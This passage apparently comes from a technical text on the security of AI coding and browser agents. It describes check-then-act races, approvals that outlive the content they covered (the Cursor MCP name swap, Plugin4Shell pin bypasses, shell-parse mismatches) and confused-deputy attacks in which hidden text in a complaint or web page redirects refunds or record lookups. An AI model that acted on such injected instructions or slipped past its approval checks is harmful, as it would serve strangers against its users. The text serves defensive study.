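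According to Bishop and Dilger, an attack is possible only if the program leaves an interval between two steps that depend on each other and someone untrusted can change the object, or what its name refers to, during that interval. Removing either condition prevents the attack. For instance, a program can safely use names in a folder that only administrators can alter.

Bishop and Dilger wrote a tool that searched source code for suspicious pairs of steps and ran it on sendmail, a mail-delivery program. It reported 24 pairs, five of which were real flaws. The worst let an attacker loosen the permissions on other people's files. Sendmail's developer fixed it by changing permissions through the file descriptor instead of the file's name. Bishop and Dilger also showed that no tool can correctly identify every such flaw in every program, so programmers do better to avoid the pattern than to rely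 on finding it later.

### Wrappers that checked a different copy

A program must make a system call to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or connect to a network. Security developers often added a wrapper that intercepts each call, inspects its arguments and either blocks it or passes it on. A wrapper looks like Anderson's reference monitor because it runs on every call, the kernel protects it from tampering, and it can be small.

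*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) showed that a program could change a system call's arguments after a wrapper had checked them. Many arguments, such as file paths and network addresses, sit in the calling program's own memory. The wrapper copied them and checked its copy, and then the kernel made a second copy from the same memory and used that. Another part of the program could change the memory between the two copies. Watson defeated protections in all three wrapper systems tested. In one of them, 16 of 23 available wrappers were vulnerable. Some attacks falsified the audit log, which recorded one command while the kernel ran another.

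In one system, the interval typically lasted 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or about 2 to 5 microseconds on Watson's machine. In another, it lasted more than 100,000 cycles, or about 31 microseconds. The attacks succeeded every time in both systems.

Watson considered several repairs that kept the wrappers, such as locking the program's memory during a call or saving the arguments in a protected place. These slowed the system down or broke legitimate programs, and some had race conditions too. The better solution was to move the check into the kernel and run it once the kernel has found the object and holds a lock that prevents changes to it.

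A check therefore belongs where the system finally resolves a name into the thing it will use. A harness's permission rule often runs earlier. It checks the text of a tool call, which may contain a file path or web address that the operating system or a remote server resolves later.

### Seconds instead of microseconds

The interval between an agent's observation and its action includes the time the model takes to decide. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. The delay between taking a screenshot and sending the resulting click or keystroke averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Xu cites a similar range for agents that operate Android phones. A person usually notices when a page changes under the cursor, but an agent of this kind doesn't take another screenshot until it has acted.

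A short calculation shows how much the length of the window matters. Suppose that changes arrive at random at an average rate r, and that the window between check and action lasts w. Divide the window into n short slices. The chance that nothing changes in one slice is about 1 − rw/n, so the chance that nothing changes in the whole window is about (1 − rw/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−rw). Therefore:

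P(at least one change in the window) = 1 − e^(−rw)

At one change a minute, r is 1/60 per second, so the chance of a change during a 5-second window is 1 − e^(−0.083), or about 8%. For a 5-millisecond window, it is about 0.008%. Over a task with 50 such actions, the chance that a change falls in at least one window is about 98% with 5-second windows and 0.4% with 5-millisecond windows.

The formula applies only to accidental changes. The average rate is irrelevant if an attacker can choose when to make the change. Watson's attacks worked every time against windows of a few microseconds.

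In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested guards on a database. The simplest one reread the record just before the write, as a separate step. When other programs changed records at random, at most 0.2% of attempts with this guard ended in an unsafe write, compared with 66% in one busy configuration without any check. When the researchers instead placed every change between the second reading and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check.

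### Gaps between tool calls

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for TOCTOU errors in agents that call tools. They built a benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, which cover banking, travel, office work and Slack, by removing the prompt-injection tasks and those needing only one tool call. They labelled 56 of the remaining 66 tasks vulnerable because an early call reads something, such as a calendar, that a later call relies on being unchanged. The label means only that an error could occur, as nobody attacked the agents during the tests.

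Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences. One rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53, probably because the requests were explicit and left the agent little choice of tools.

Another defence was a monitor. Before the agent started, GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and marked pairs of calls that could form a risky check and use. The monitor was designed to stop the agent before it completed a marked pair and alert the user. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans. Tool descriptions do not show whether a particular request depends on the earlier result.

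The third defence fused a risky pair of tools into one, so the agent did not return to the model between the two operations. On the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Lilienthal and Hong call the fused tools atomic, but the remaining gap shows that the operations still happen one after the other. Fusing suits only pairs where the model does not need to read the first result before choosing the second action.

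With all three defences together, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight to about five in a set of 66 tasks. The 12% is surprisingly low, given that Lilienthal and Hong had labelled 55 of the 66 plans vulnerable. A monitor that detects 14% of vulnerable plans would flag a similar share, so both percentages may leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

These figures don't measure how often an attack would succeed, but they suggest that careful wording and a list of suspicious tool pairs will leave most gaps open. Fusing tools helped much more, because shortening a gap by 95% makes an accidental change during it about 95% less likely, though an attacker who can time the change may still succeed.

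### Pages that move before the click

Of the 39 papers in his survey of execution security, Rashidi found only two devoted to TOCTOU errors, the one by Lilienthal and Hong and another on agents that use a web browser. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes website. An agent looks at the home page and decides to click on a link, but an advertisement loads over the link while the model is processing the page, so the click opens the advertisement. No attacker is involved, but the owner of a hostile page could schedule the same change.

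Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites, covering three kinds of change:

- **The layout moves.** A pop-up appears where the agent was about to click.
- **A value changes.** A ticket costs $500 when the agent checks it against the user's $600 limit, and $700 by the time the agent buys it.
- **Something expires.** A one-time password stops working before the agent submits it, and the agent may get stuck requesting new ones.

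Every agent failed on some pages, and seven failed on all 14. The other three withstood the layout changes because they selected a page element instead of a screen position. They still activated the right link when a pop-up covered it, just as a program holding a file descriptor still reaches the right file. But this did not protect them when the price beside the right button had changed.

A warning in the agent's instructions to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, because the model chose its action before the page changed. Jiang and colleagues then added a monitor to one of the agents that had failed on every page. The monitor records changes to the page while the model is choosing an action. Just before the agent acts, the monitor checks this record and cancels the action if it finds a relevant change. In ten runs on each of the 14 pages, the monitor let no errors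 through and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

Some of that success comes from caution, because the monitor cancels an action whether the change is harmful or not. Many pages keep refreshing their advertisements, which could trigger needless cancellations. The tests measured errors and delay, but not how many legitimate tasks the agent could still finish.

About 0.13 seconds remained between the final check and the click, whereas a model typically took 5 to 15 seconds to reason about a step. Jiang and colleagues calculated an attacker's chance of timing a change to fall within that window. If the final check is equally likely to occur at any moment in a span of length L, and the window has a shorter length w, the attacker's best single guess succeeds with probability w/L. They estimated that planning took between 10 and 15 seconds, so L is 5 seconds and the chance is 0.13/5, or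 2.6%. In practice, attackers who scheduled a change at a fixed time succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and those who picked a random time succeeded in 3.

That rate is low for one visit, but a hostile page may get many visits, which raises the chance that at least one attack succeeds. The low rate also depends on the attacker not knowing when the final check happens. Some of Watson's wrappers changed the arguments after checking them, so the attacking program could watch for that change to tell when the check had happened.

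### A second look at the wrong thing

A recheck also has to examine whatever determines the action's outcome. Xu built one for desktop agents that takes another screenshot just before each action, compares it with the first, and checks for suspicious new windows. It stopped the agent in all 180 trials in which an attacker's window or notification appeared after the first screenshot, and it raised no false alarms in 30 runs without an attacker.

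Xu then tried a transparent layer placed over a web page. The layer captured the agent's click and sent the form to the attacker, but the two screenshots looked the same. The recheck stopped the agent in only one of 45 trials, because of an unrelated flicker in the browser. Comparing pictures more carefully would not have helped, since the difference was in the page's structure. A monitor inside the browser is better placed to detect it. (Xu's attacker could already run programs on the victim's computer, which is a stronger position than owning a web page the agent visits.)

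In another case, the agent inspected one download of a script but ran another. In *Bypassing Cursor Agents Guardrails through a Script Inspection Design Flaw*, Lavi (2026) asked Cursor's agent to install a tool from a website. The agent downloaded the installation script, read it and judged it safe. It then ran the website's recommended command, which downloaded the script again and executed it immediately. The server sent a harmless script the first time and one that could read the machine's access keys the second time.

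The server could distinguish the second request from the first however soon it came, so a faster agent would have been just as vulnerable. Reading the first script more carefully would not have helped either. Lavi recommends running the copy that the agent has already inspected, or verifying its hash before execution. The harness can compute the hash from the inspected copy, so it doesn't need to rely on one from the website. Cursor's developers ruled the report out of scope because the user had asked the agent to install software from an untrusted site.

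### Comparing the cures

*When AI Agents Commit* (2026) requires that "a successful check remain protected through use". Four common methods meet this requirement to different degrees.

| Method | Example | Remaining weakness | If a remote service holds the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the check and the action one atomic (indivisible) step | A database changes a record only if its approval is still valid | Misses any condition that the designer left out | Works if the service accepts conditional requests |
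| Act on the checked copy | The harness runs the script it saved and inspected | The copy may be out of date | Works for content that the agent runs or sends, but not for the service's own records |
| Verify a version number or hash at use | A server rejects an edit if the document has a newer version | Harmless changes also block the action | Works if the service makes the comparison as part of the action |
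| Recheck just before acting | A browser agent looks for page changes before it clicks | A change can still arrive after the recheck | Usually possible, but always leaves a gap |

Zheng and colleagues compared several of these methods on 16 kinds of database operation. In one, an agent is preparing to publish a dataset that has passed validation. While the agent is planning, another program may add a harmless audit note to the record or mark the validation as failed, which makes publishing unsafe. Either change raises the record's version number.

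A guard that compared version numbers as part of the write allowed no unsafe writes in the main tests, but it also blocked the action after 80% of the harmless changes. A guard that tested the conditions for safety, such as whether the data still passed validation, also allowed no unsafe writes and never blocked the action after a harmless change. Agents safely completed 74.4% of all trials with this guard and 38.1% with the version check.

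The better guard depends on a complete list of conditions. The researchers tested it on five dangers missing from the list, such as an expired approval, and it stopped none of them. The version check stopped three because the record itself had changed, but missed the other two, where the relevant change was in a different table.

In one of those two cases, the agent deletes a file just as another program starts to rely on it. Adding a search for such programs to the delete command did not fix this, because the search could miss one that registered while the command was running. Requiring the delete command and the other program to take the same lock before proceeding fixed the problem. With the lock, none of the 100 overlapping trials ended in an unsafe deletion, and the median deletion time rose from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds, which is short enough for locks to be practical. A harness that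 held the lock during a ten-second model call would block any other program that needed it, so the harness should take the lock only after the model has returned its decision.

The harness also has to keep the version number itself. Zheng and colleagues tested a guard that used the number the model wrote in its request, and 4.9% of writes were unsafe. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a wrong number in 43.7% of its requests. Sometimes another program's change raised the real version to the wrong number the model had given, and the guard then approved an action based on old information.

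An agent may try the same unsafe action again after a guard blocks it, but a clear message makes this less likely. Agents did so after 48.2% of blocks when they learned only that the version had changed and received a possibly outdated copy of the record, compared with 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value. The guard still has to block these repeated attempts.

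### When someone else holds the object

A harness can save a script or lock a local database record, but it cannot lock a customer's bank balance or a colleague's calendar, so the service that holds the data has to make the final comparison. Many services can do this. HTTP, the web's standard protocol, lets a program attach the version it last read to an edit, and a server that supports this feature refuses the edit if the version has changed. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers, has a similar check, and Amazon's DynamoDB database accepts conditional writes. A tool built on such a service should automatically use these features with the version the harness recorded when the agent read the data.

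If the permission and the data belong to different systems, a conditional write to the data is not enough. Zheng and colleagues tested a setup where one service confirmed that the agent had permission and a database then made the change without rechecking it. When someone withdrew the permission between the two steps, the change still went ahead, which made 9.1% of all writes unsafe. They suggest that the first service issue a token recording its decision, which the database would validate as part of the write.

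An agent cannot yet tell a browser to click a button only if the price beside it is still $500. Jiang and colleagues propose adding this kind of conditional instruction, or letting an agent briefly freeze the relevant part of a page. Until browsers support one of these, an agent that buys through a web page can only recheck the price and accept the risk that it changes before the click. If the seller offers a programming interface that accepts a maximum price, the agent should use that instead.

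Some actions, such as sending an email, have no condition that a service could test. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back outgoing effects while the agent works. Before releasing them, it checks the whole set of actions against the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the policy in force. If the check fails, it discards the held effects and undoes the local changes.

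## Does an approval cover what is later run?

The gap between an agent's check and its action usually lasts seconds. But a harness may store an approval for months so the user doesn't have to answer the same question every day. If the files it was based on change in that time, the harness may run something that nobody approved.

An approval can fail to cover what is later run when the harness attaches it to something other than the content that was reviewed. Harnesses have attached approvals to a folder, to a tool server's name, to an identifier they never verified, and to a checker's misreading of a command. In the notation for mediation, the trace then contains allow(p, a, c) for the reviewed content c, followed by eff(p, a, c′) for different content c′.

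### Approving a name

In 2025 the Cursor editor asked for approval the first time it found an MCP server in a project's configuration. Each entry in the configuration gives a server's name and the command that starts it. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) showed that Cursor attached the approval to the name alone. If someone later replaced the command, Cursor ran the new one each time the user opened the project, without asking again.

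According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an attacker needed write access either to the user's own files or to a branch of a shared project the user was working on. Colleagues on a project often have the second kind of access, and so does anyone who steals a colleague's login.

Cursor's developers released a fix in version 1.3, thirteen days after receiving the report. The release notes didn't mention it, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to the configuration, even an added space, made Cursor ask for approval again. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

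File names can mislead an approver too. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found a way around approval in six coding assistants by using symbolic links. These are file names that lead to other files, like the link in the xterm example.

### Trusting a folder's future contents

In February 2026 Mindgard reported a similar problem in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. When a user accepts the trust dialog, these harnesses record the folder but not its contents. Suppose a commit from a colleague's account later changes the command for a tool server. The user downloads the commit with the day's other updates, and the harness runs the new command at the next launch.

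Mindgard found nine other routes in Claude Code. Some could run commands, and others could leak data or inject prompts. In Codex, a project's configuration can also influence the sandbox and the approval policy, so a later commit could weaken other checks. Gemini CLI lists tool servers in its first trust dialog but doesn't ask again when they change.

All three vendors closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability. Anthropic said that trusting a workspace means trusting the repository's ongoing contents, and that users should rely on pull requests and code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI replied that the user had already trusted the repository, and that asking again could cause approval fatigue, in which people who see too many questions stop reading them. It added that several developer tools might each ask about the same change. Google said the behaviour was intended.

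The vendors have a point, since a hostile commit could also change the tests the developer is about to run. But the agent runs tests through a tool call, which is subject to the permission rules and possibly a sandbox, whereas Claude Code starts a tool server outside both.

Mindgard argues that users don't know they are making such a broad decision. The dialog doesn't mention future commits or future contributors. An approval given in January also covers commits made in July by a new contractor, or by a thief with a stolen access token. Code review may not catch such a change either, because a reviewer can easily miss one altered word in a pull request that touches forty files, especially if they don't know that the word determines which program starts.

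Mindgard responds to the concern about fatigue by arguing that these files often stay the same for months, so most users would see no extra questions in an ordinary week. It gives no measurements, but other vendors have already accepted the extra questions. Cursor now asks for approval after every change, and according to Microsoft's VS Code documentation, which Mindgard quotes, users must confirm their trust when they add a server or change its configuration.

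OpenAI also accepts extra prompts in one part of Codex, which by August 2026 asked users to review any project hook that had changed. Fatigue is a strong argument against asking users after every commit, but a much weaker one against asking about the few lines that start programs, and Mindgard has the better case there.

### A pin that nobody compared

A plugin bundles extensions such as skills, hooks and tool servers so users can install them together. Users usually get plugins from a marketplace, a catalogue that tells the harness where to fetch each one. Because an author can change a plugin after someone has reviewed it, the marketplace can pin the plugin to a single commit. Git identifies a commit by a 40-character hash that depends on its contents, so an approval attached to that hash should cover only the code the reviewer read.

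*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security firm AIR on 17 September 2026, showed that four agents did not enforce this. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked what they received. Git accepts several kinds of name in such a request, and whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make the request lead to different code. The agent installed that code and reported it as the pinned version. Gemini CLI instead downloaded the right commit but then put other files on the disk.

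The hash could have tied the approval to the content, but the agents used it only as a name to look up. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix in which the agent, after fetching the plugin, checks which commit is in the folder and stops if that commit does not match the pin.

An attacker first had to control the plugin's repository, for example by stealing a maintainer's account or taking over an abandoned project. This is realistic, since AIR's earlier research described 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents, that attackers could hijack through the repositories behind them. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace an installed, harmless plugin without any action by the user, as Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*.

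AIR's own account suggests that fewer plugins were exposed than its headline about millions of affected agents implies. GitHub does not allow the kind of name that the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot needed, so a dangerous plugin for those agents had to come from another hosting site. A marketplace could therefore have protected users of these three agents by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, but that would have excluded hosts the agents officially support and would not have helped with Gemini CLI. AIR, which sells its own marketplace, concludes that only the agent can fully restore the guarantee, because the agent turns the pin into files.

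AIR told all four vendors in June, and their responses differed:

- **Anthropic** fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, released that month. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no mention of the fix in the release notes.
- **OpenAI** fixed Codex in version 0.146.0 and listed the new verification step in its public changelog. AIR confirmed the fix in August.
- **Microsoft**, which owns GitHub, had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published. Digital Matters found none in the changelog ten days later, although GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as immune to changes in a repository's branches.
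- **Google** said it would not patch Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program.

Digital Matters also found no CVE number or vendor advisory. Users who read release notes to decide when to update Claude Code would have had no reason to hurry.

A verified hash proves that the files are the ones somebody pinned, but not that the right person wrote them. The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026) reports that attackers disguised malicious commits by exploiting gaps in the pinning used by GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks for software projects. A new kind of file that records the pinned versions does not establish where the commits came from.

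### Two readings of one command

Many harnesses let users approve harmless commands in advance, so that the agent can run them without asking. The harness works out from each command's text which programs it will start, then checks them against a list of permitted programs. The shell, the program that carries out typed commands, then interprets the same text by its own rules. If the two interpretations differ, the shell can run a command that the user didn't approve.

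Cornelißen describes two advisories from October 2026 about such differences. Mistral Vibe, a coding agent, analysed each command without running it. Text that the analyser treated as ordinary data could become a further command once the shell processed it, so the shell ran both commands when the analyser had detected only the permitted one. Mistral fixed this in version 2.25.4, about a month before the advisory appeared.

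Another agent, Roo Code, removed parts of a command before comparing the rest with its list. This could change the command's meaning, so that the remaining text appeared to start a permitted program when the shell would start a different one. The flaw matters only if the user has turned on automatic approval for commands. An instruction hidden in a project file could then lead the model to write such a command, and Roo Code would run it without asking the user. The developers had archived the project in May, so its final version still has the flaw. Cornelißen advises users to switch to an agent that still receives updates.

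In both cases, the text is the same when it is checked and when it is run, so comparing hashes of it would not reveal the problem. The harness has to ensure that only one interpretation counts, which it can do by starting the program directly, without a shell, using the arguments that the checker extracted.

Some commands need the shell, for instance to pass one program's output to another. The safe default for these is to automatically approve only the commands the checker fully understands and ask the user about the rest. A sandbox is still worthwhile because users can also misread complicated commands.

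### Binding an approval to content

Mindgard proposes a remedy for approvals that outlive the files they covered. Suppose a project defines a tool server whose command runs a script, `start.py`, which in turn loads a second file, `helper.py`. A content-bound approval would work like this:

1. **List the content.** Before asking the user, the harness collects the server's definition and every file it refers to, including files that those files refer to. Here the list contains the definition, `start.py` and `helper.py`.
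2. **Hash it.** The harness computes a hash of each item, using a function such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.
3. **Store the hashes with the decision.** If the user approves, the harness records what the approval covered.
4. **Compare at launch.** At the start of each later session, the harness computes the hashes again.
5. **Show the difference and ask again.** If anything has changed, the harness shows the old and new versions and who made the change. It starts the server only if the user approves, and then stores the new hashes.

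Write H for the hash function and f₁, …, fₙ for the items on the list. The stored record R and the record R′ computed at launch are:

R = {(name of fᵢ, H(fᵢ)) at approval}

R′ = {(name of fᵢ, H(fᵢ)) at launch}

The harness may start the server without asking for approval only if R′ = R. The records include file names, so adding or deleting a file also makes them differ. The harness should then run the same copies it hashed.

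If the harness shows the user what changed, the decision is easier than it was in the original trust dialog. A changed line is much quicker to read than a whole project, and the user can check with the colleague who changed it. In an automated run, the harness should leave the changed server off.

The table compares this approval with three narrower ones. It shows whether the harness would ask again after each kind of change.

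| What changes after approval | Approval of a folder | Approval of a server's name | Hash of the definition only | Hash of the definition and listed files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The command in the definition | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The script that the command runs | No | No | No | Yes |
| A file that the script loads | No | No | No | Yes, if it is on the list |
| The behaviour of a remote server | No | No | No | No |

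Codex's separate review of hooks matches the fourth column and improves on trusting a folder. According to Datadog Security Labs, version 0.129.0 began hashing hook definitions, except those that administrators manage, and version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. Codex skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it, according to OpenAI's *Hooks* documentation.

However, the hash does not cover the scripts that a definition names, and hooks often consist of little more than a script's location. In OpenAI's main sample configuration, all six hooks run a separate Python script, and five of those scripts are inside the project folder. One of the five is meant to check shell commands before the agent runs them. If a later commit changed that script to approve everything, the definition and its hash would stay the same, and Codex would run the altered script without asking.

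Skipping a changed hook until the user reviews it prevents an unapproved hook from doing harm, but if the hook is a safety check, it also removes the protection the hook provided. Even a contributor's trivial edit to the definition of a command-checking hook stops it from running until that review. Codex warns at startup that hooks need review, but a stricter harness would also block the actions the hook was supposed to check. Organisations can avoid the problem by managing such hooks centrally, because Codex treats managed hooks as trusted by policy and users can't turn them off in its hook menu. The organisation then has to protect the scripts itself, since Codex does not distribute them.

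### How much to include

The harness may not be able to produce a complete list of files beforehand, because a script can choose which file to load, or download more code, while it is running. The harness could instead hash the whole folder that holds the server's code, or run the server in a sandbox where it can read only the listed files and cannot download others.

The more items the harness hashes, the more often it must ask the user for approval. Most users would rarely see a prompt if it hashed only tool-server definitions, but hashing every file in the project would trigger one after every update and justify OpenAI's concern about fatigue. Scripts that run at startup fall in between. They are worth including because they run without any further check, whereas the project's ordinary source code changes too often for this method and needs a sandbox instead.

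Cursor prompts the user again even if the only change is an added space. A harness could avoid this by ignoring spacing and other apparently harmless differences when it computes the hash, but only if the program that reads the configuration is certain to ignore them too. Otherwise, the harness would repeat Roo Code's mistake of discarding something that mattered. Hashing the definition after the harness has parsed it is safer, provided the harness launches the server from that same parsed version.

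The stored approvals also need protection. Codex keeps its hook approvals in a configuration file in the user's home folder. docs.rs' *sidekick 0.7.0* documents a tool that protects unsaved work in the Neovim text editor from coding agents. To save users a step, the tool can calculate the hash that Codex expects for the tool's own hooks and write the approval into that file, so Codex never prompts the user. A malicious program with write access to the file could approve its own hooks in the same way, so the agent's commands should not have permission to write there.

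A hash on the user's machine cannot cover what a remote server does. Red Hat (2026) points out that the operator of a remote tool server can change what the server returns without a commit, a review or an automated test. A plugin that pins the server's address fixes only where requests go. Comparing tool descriptions with a stored record, as Trail of Bits' wrapper does, would not detect the change if the server kept the same descriptions but handled requests differently.

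## Whose authority does a permitted tool call use?

Even if a harness runs exactly the tool call it checked, the call can serve someone who had no right to make it. An agent usually works with its user's credentials, but text in a stranger's email or web page may have prompted the call. If the user may issue refunds, a check on the agent's permissions will also allow a refund that a stranger prompted. Such a check fails the authority condition because it doesn't establish whose request the call serves. The best-known example of this problem is about fifty years old and doesn't involve AI.

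### How a compiler overwrote the billing records

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed inessential details. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's staff had also made the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file called STAT in its own directory, SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write any file in SYSX.

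The company's billing file, BILL, was in the same directory. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. Three things then happened:

1. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing.
2. The operating system found the compiler's licence for SYSX and opened the file.
3. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records, which Tymshare lost.

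The user had no permission to write to BILL, and nobody had meant the compiler to write there either. The staff had granted the licence so that the compiler could write to STAT, but it also covered everything else in the directory.

Hardy considers several repairs inside the compiler and rejects them all. The compiler could refuse to write output to other directories, but users have good reasons to name files there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but then somebody would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the licence.

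Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's position as a program that "serves two masters". It was supposed to use its own licence for the statistics and the user's permission for the debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two. Some programs soon turned out to need more than two sources of authority, and the company also had permissions that did not involve files.

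### Ambient authority and capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for permission that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a door that opens by itself for anyone allowed through. With Unix file permissions, for example, a program asks to open a file by name without presenting a credential, and the system allows or refuses the request according to who is running the program.

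The alternative is a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. In Hardy's fix, the compiler holds a capability for STAT and uses it only for statistics. The user passes in a second capability for the debugging output. A user who may not write to BILL has no capability for that file, so the attack cannot start. According to Miller and colleagues, the file descriptors described earlier come close to capabilities, because a program that receives one can use the open file without looking up its name.

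Security researchers had raised three standard objections to capabilities, and Miller and colleagues answer each.

**Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities and access control lists differ in more than how they store permissions.** The objection that they are equivalent comes from the access matrix, the table of users and resources described earlier, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson set out in 1971. An access control list stores a column of the table with the resource, and a list of capabilities stores a row with the program. But the table leaves out how a program refers to a resource. With access control lists, the name and the permission reach the system separately, so a program can use a name from one party with a permission from another, as happened at Tymshare. In practice, the lists also grant permissions to user accounts, so every program a user starts gets all of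 that user's permissions. Capability systems can give each running program its own permissions.

Most real capability systems can limit how a capability spreads, because Alice can pass something to Bob only if she already holds a capability to reach him. The objection that a system cannot confine capabilities, since Alice could hand hers to anyone, goes back to a 1984 argument. That argument assumed programs could write capabilities wherever they could write data, but nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data.

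Nobody can take back a capability itself, but Alice can give Bob access to Carol that she can later revoke. She gives him a capability to a forwarder that passes his messages on to Carol. When she switches the forwarder off, Bob loses his access to Carol, and so does anyone he passed the capability to.

The replies hold for systems that protect capabilities from copying. They don't apply to the access tokens most agents use, which are strings of characters. Anyone who obtains the string can use it, so a harness should keep tokens out of the model's context.

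Even in a proper capability system, a deputy has to keep track of what each capability is for to stay safe. Miller and colleagues imagine a program that has a separate capability for each purpose but tries every one it holds when access is denied. This program can be confused just as Hardy's compiler was.

An agent could easily choose the wrong capability from among those it holds. Suppose it is working through a queue of complaints and has one capability to refund customer A and another to refund customer B. If A's complaint contains a hidden instruction to refund B, the model may use B's capability, which is valid. Capabilities don't prevent this mistake because they only stop an agent from using rights it never received. The harness can narrow the choice by supplying only A's capability while the model is reading A's complaint.

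### An agent as a confusable deputy

Confused deputies were already a practical problem before agents. Hartman describes a flaw that two instructors at the training organisation SANS reported in 2024 in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a service with access to all its customers' cloud accounts. Under certain conditions, the service could disclose one customer's security findings to outsiders. An agent is a deputy that takes instructions in ordinary language from whatever it reads.

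| Tymshare's compiler | An agent that handles refunds |
|---|---|
| The compiler has a licence to write in SYSX | The agent has a support worker's payment credentials |
| A user supplies the name of a file | A document supplies a payee and an amount |
| The operating system checks the compiler's licence | The payment service checks the agent's credentials |
| The compiler overwrites the billing records | The service pays the wrong customer |

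An agent is easier to confuse than the compiler. The compiler's code kept its two purposes apart and lacked only a way to express them, but a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's document as one sequence of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable". He argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only limit the damage from this kind, mainly with safeguards outside the model. He endorses the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no tools that a stranger shouldn't use.

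Closing one attack route leaves the underlying cause in place. SC Media makes this point about a 2026 patch that closed one route for stealing data through a prompt-injection flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents.

In some applications, the harness already identifies whose authority should apply. Quarkslab's *Agentic AI the confused deputy problem* (2026) demonstrates this with a mock medical assistant whose tool fetched a patient's history by patient number. The model supplied the number, and the tool used it without checking it. At first, a patient could read someone else's records just by asking. Quarkslab's researcher then added a line to the system prompt restricting the assistant to the signed-in patient. The model refused the direct request but followed an instruction hidden in a web page about diabetes research.

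The repair changed the tool to compare the requested number with the identity of the signed-in user, which came from the web session and not from the model. A shorter version took the parameter away from the model and always fetched the signed-in patient's record, so the model could not request another patient's record even if a document had completely misled it.

### A refund of 40 becomes a refund of 400

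Quarkslab's repair works because a patient is allowed to read only one record. But a support worker is allowed to refund any customer, so the worker's identity isn't enough to determine which refund is right.

Suppose the worker asks an agent to refund 40 to customer A and attaches A's complaint. Text hidden in the complaint induces the model to request a refund of 400 to customer B instead. Several checks could examine the call:

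| What the check compares | Refund of 400 to B |
|---|---|
| The tool's name with the list of tools the agent may use | Passes |
| The arguments with the required format | Passes: B is a customer number and 400 is a number |
| The credentials with the payment account | Passes: they belong to the worker |
| The arguments with fixed limits, such as any existing customer and at most 500 | Passes |
| The payee and amount with the worker's request | **Fails:** the worker asked for 40 to A |

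In the notation for mediation, the worker's request justifies allow(worker, refund A, 40). The side effect would be eff(author of the hidden text, refund B, 400), which differs in party, action and content. A check on the tool's name in effect approves every refund, so it doesn't detect the mismatch.

To make the last comparison, the harness needs a record of the request that the complaint cannot influence. It should extract the payee and amount before the model reads the attachment, and store them outside the model's context. Because people phrase requests in many ways, a language model can do the extracting, as long as it receives only the worker's own words.

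### What agent frameworks check by default

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the loop and runs the tool calls. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit looked for a check that examines the actual argument values after the model writes a tool call, and blocks the call from taking effect unless it passes.

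LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all lacked such a check by default. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent has, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating (Hardy uses "capability" differently). When the model requests a tool, LangChain finds it by name, usually validates the format of the arguments, and runs it. LlamaIndex does much the same. Stripe's toolkit also has a list of permitted actions and works with access keys of limited scope, but within those limits its public code forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplied. Developers can add their own checks, including human approval. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote server, which may have further checks.

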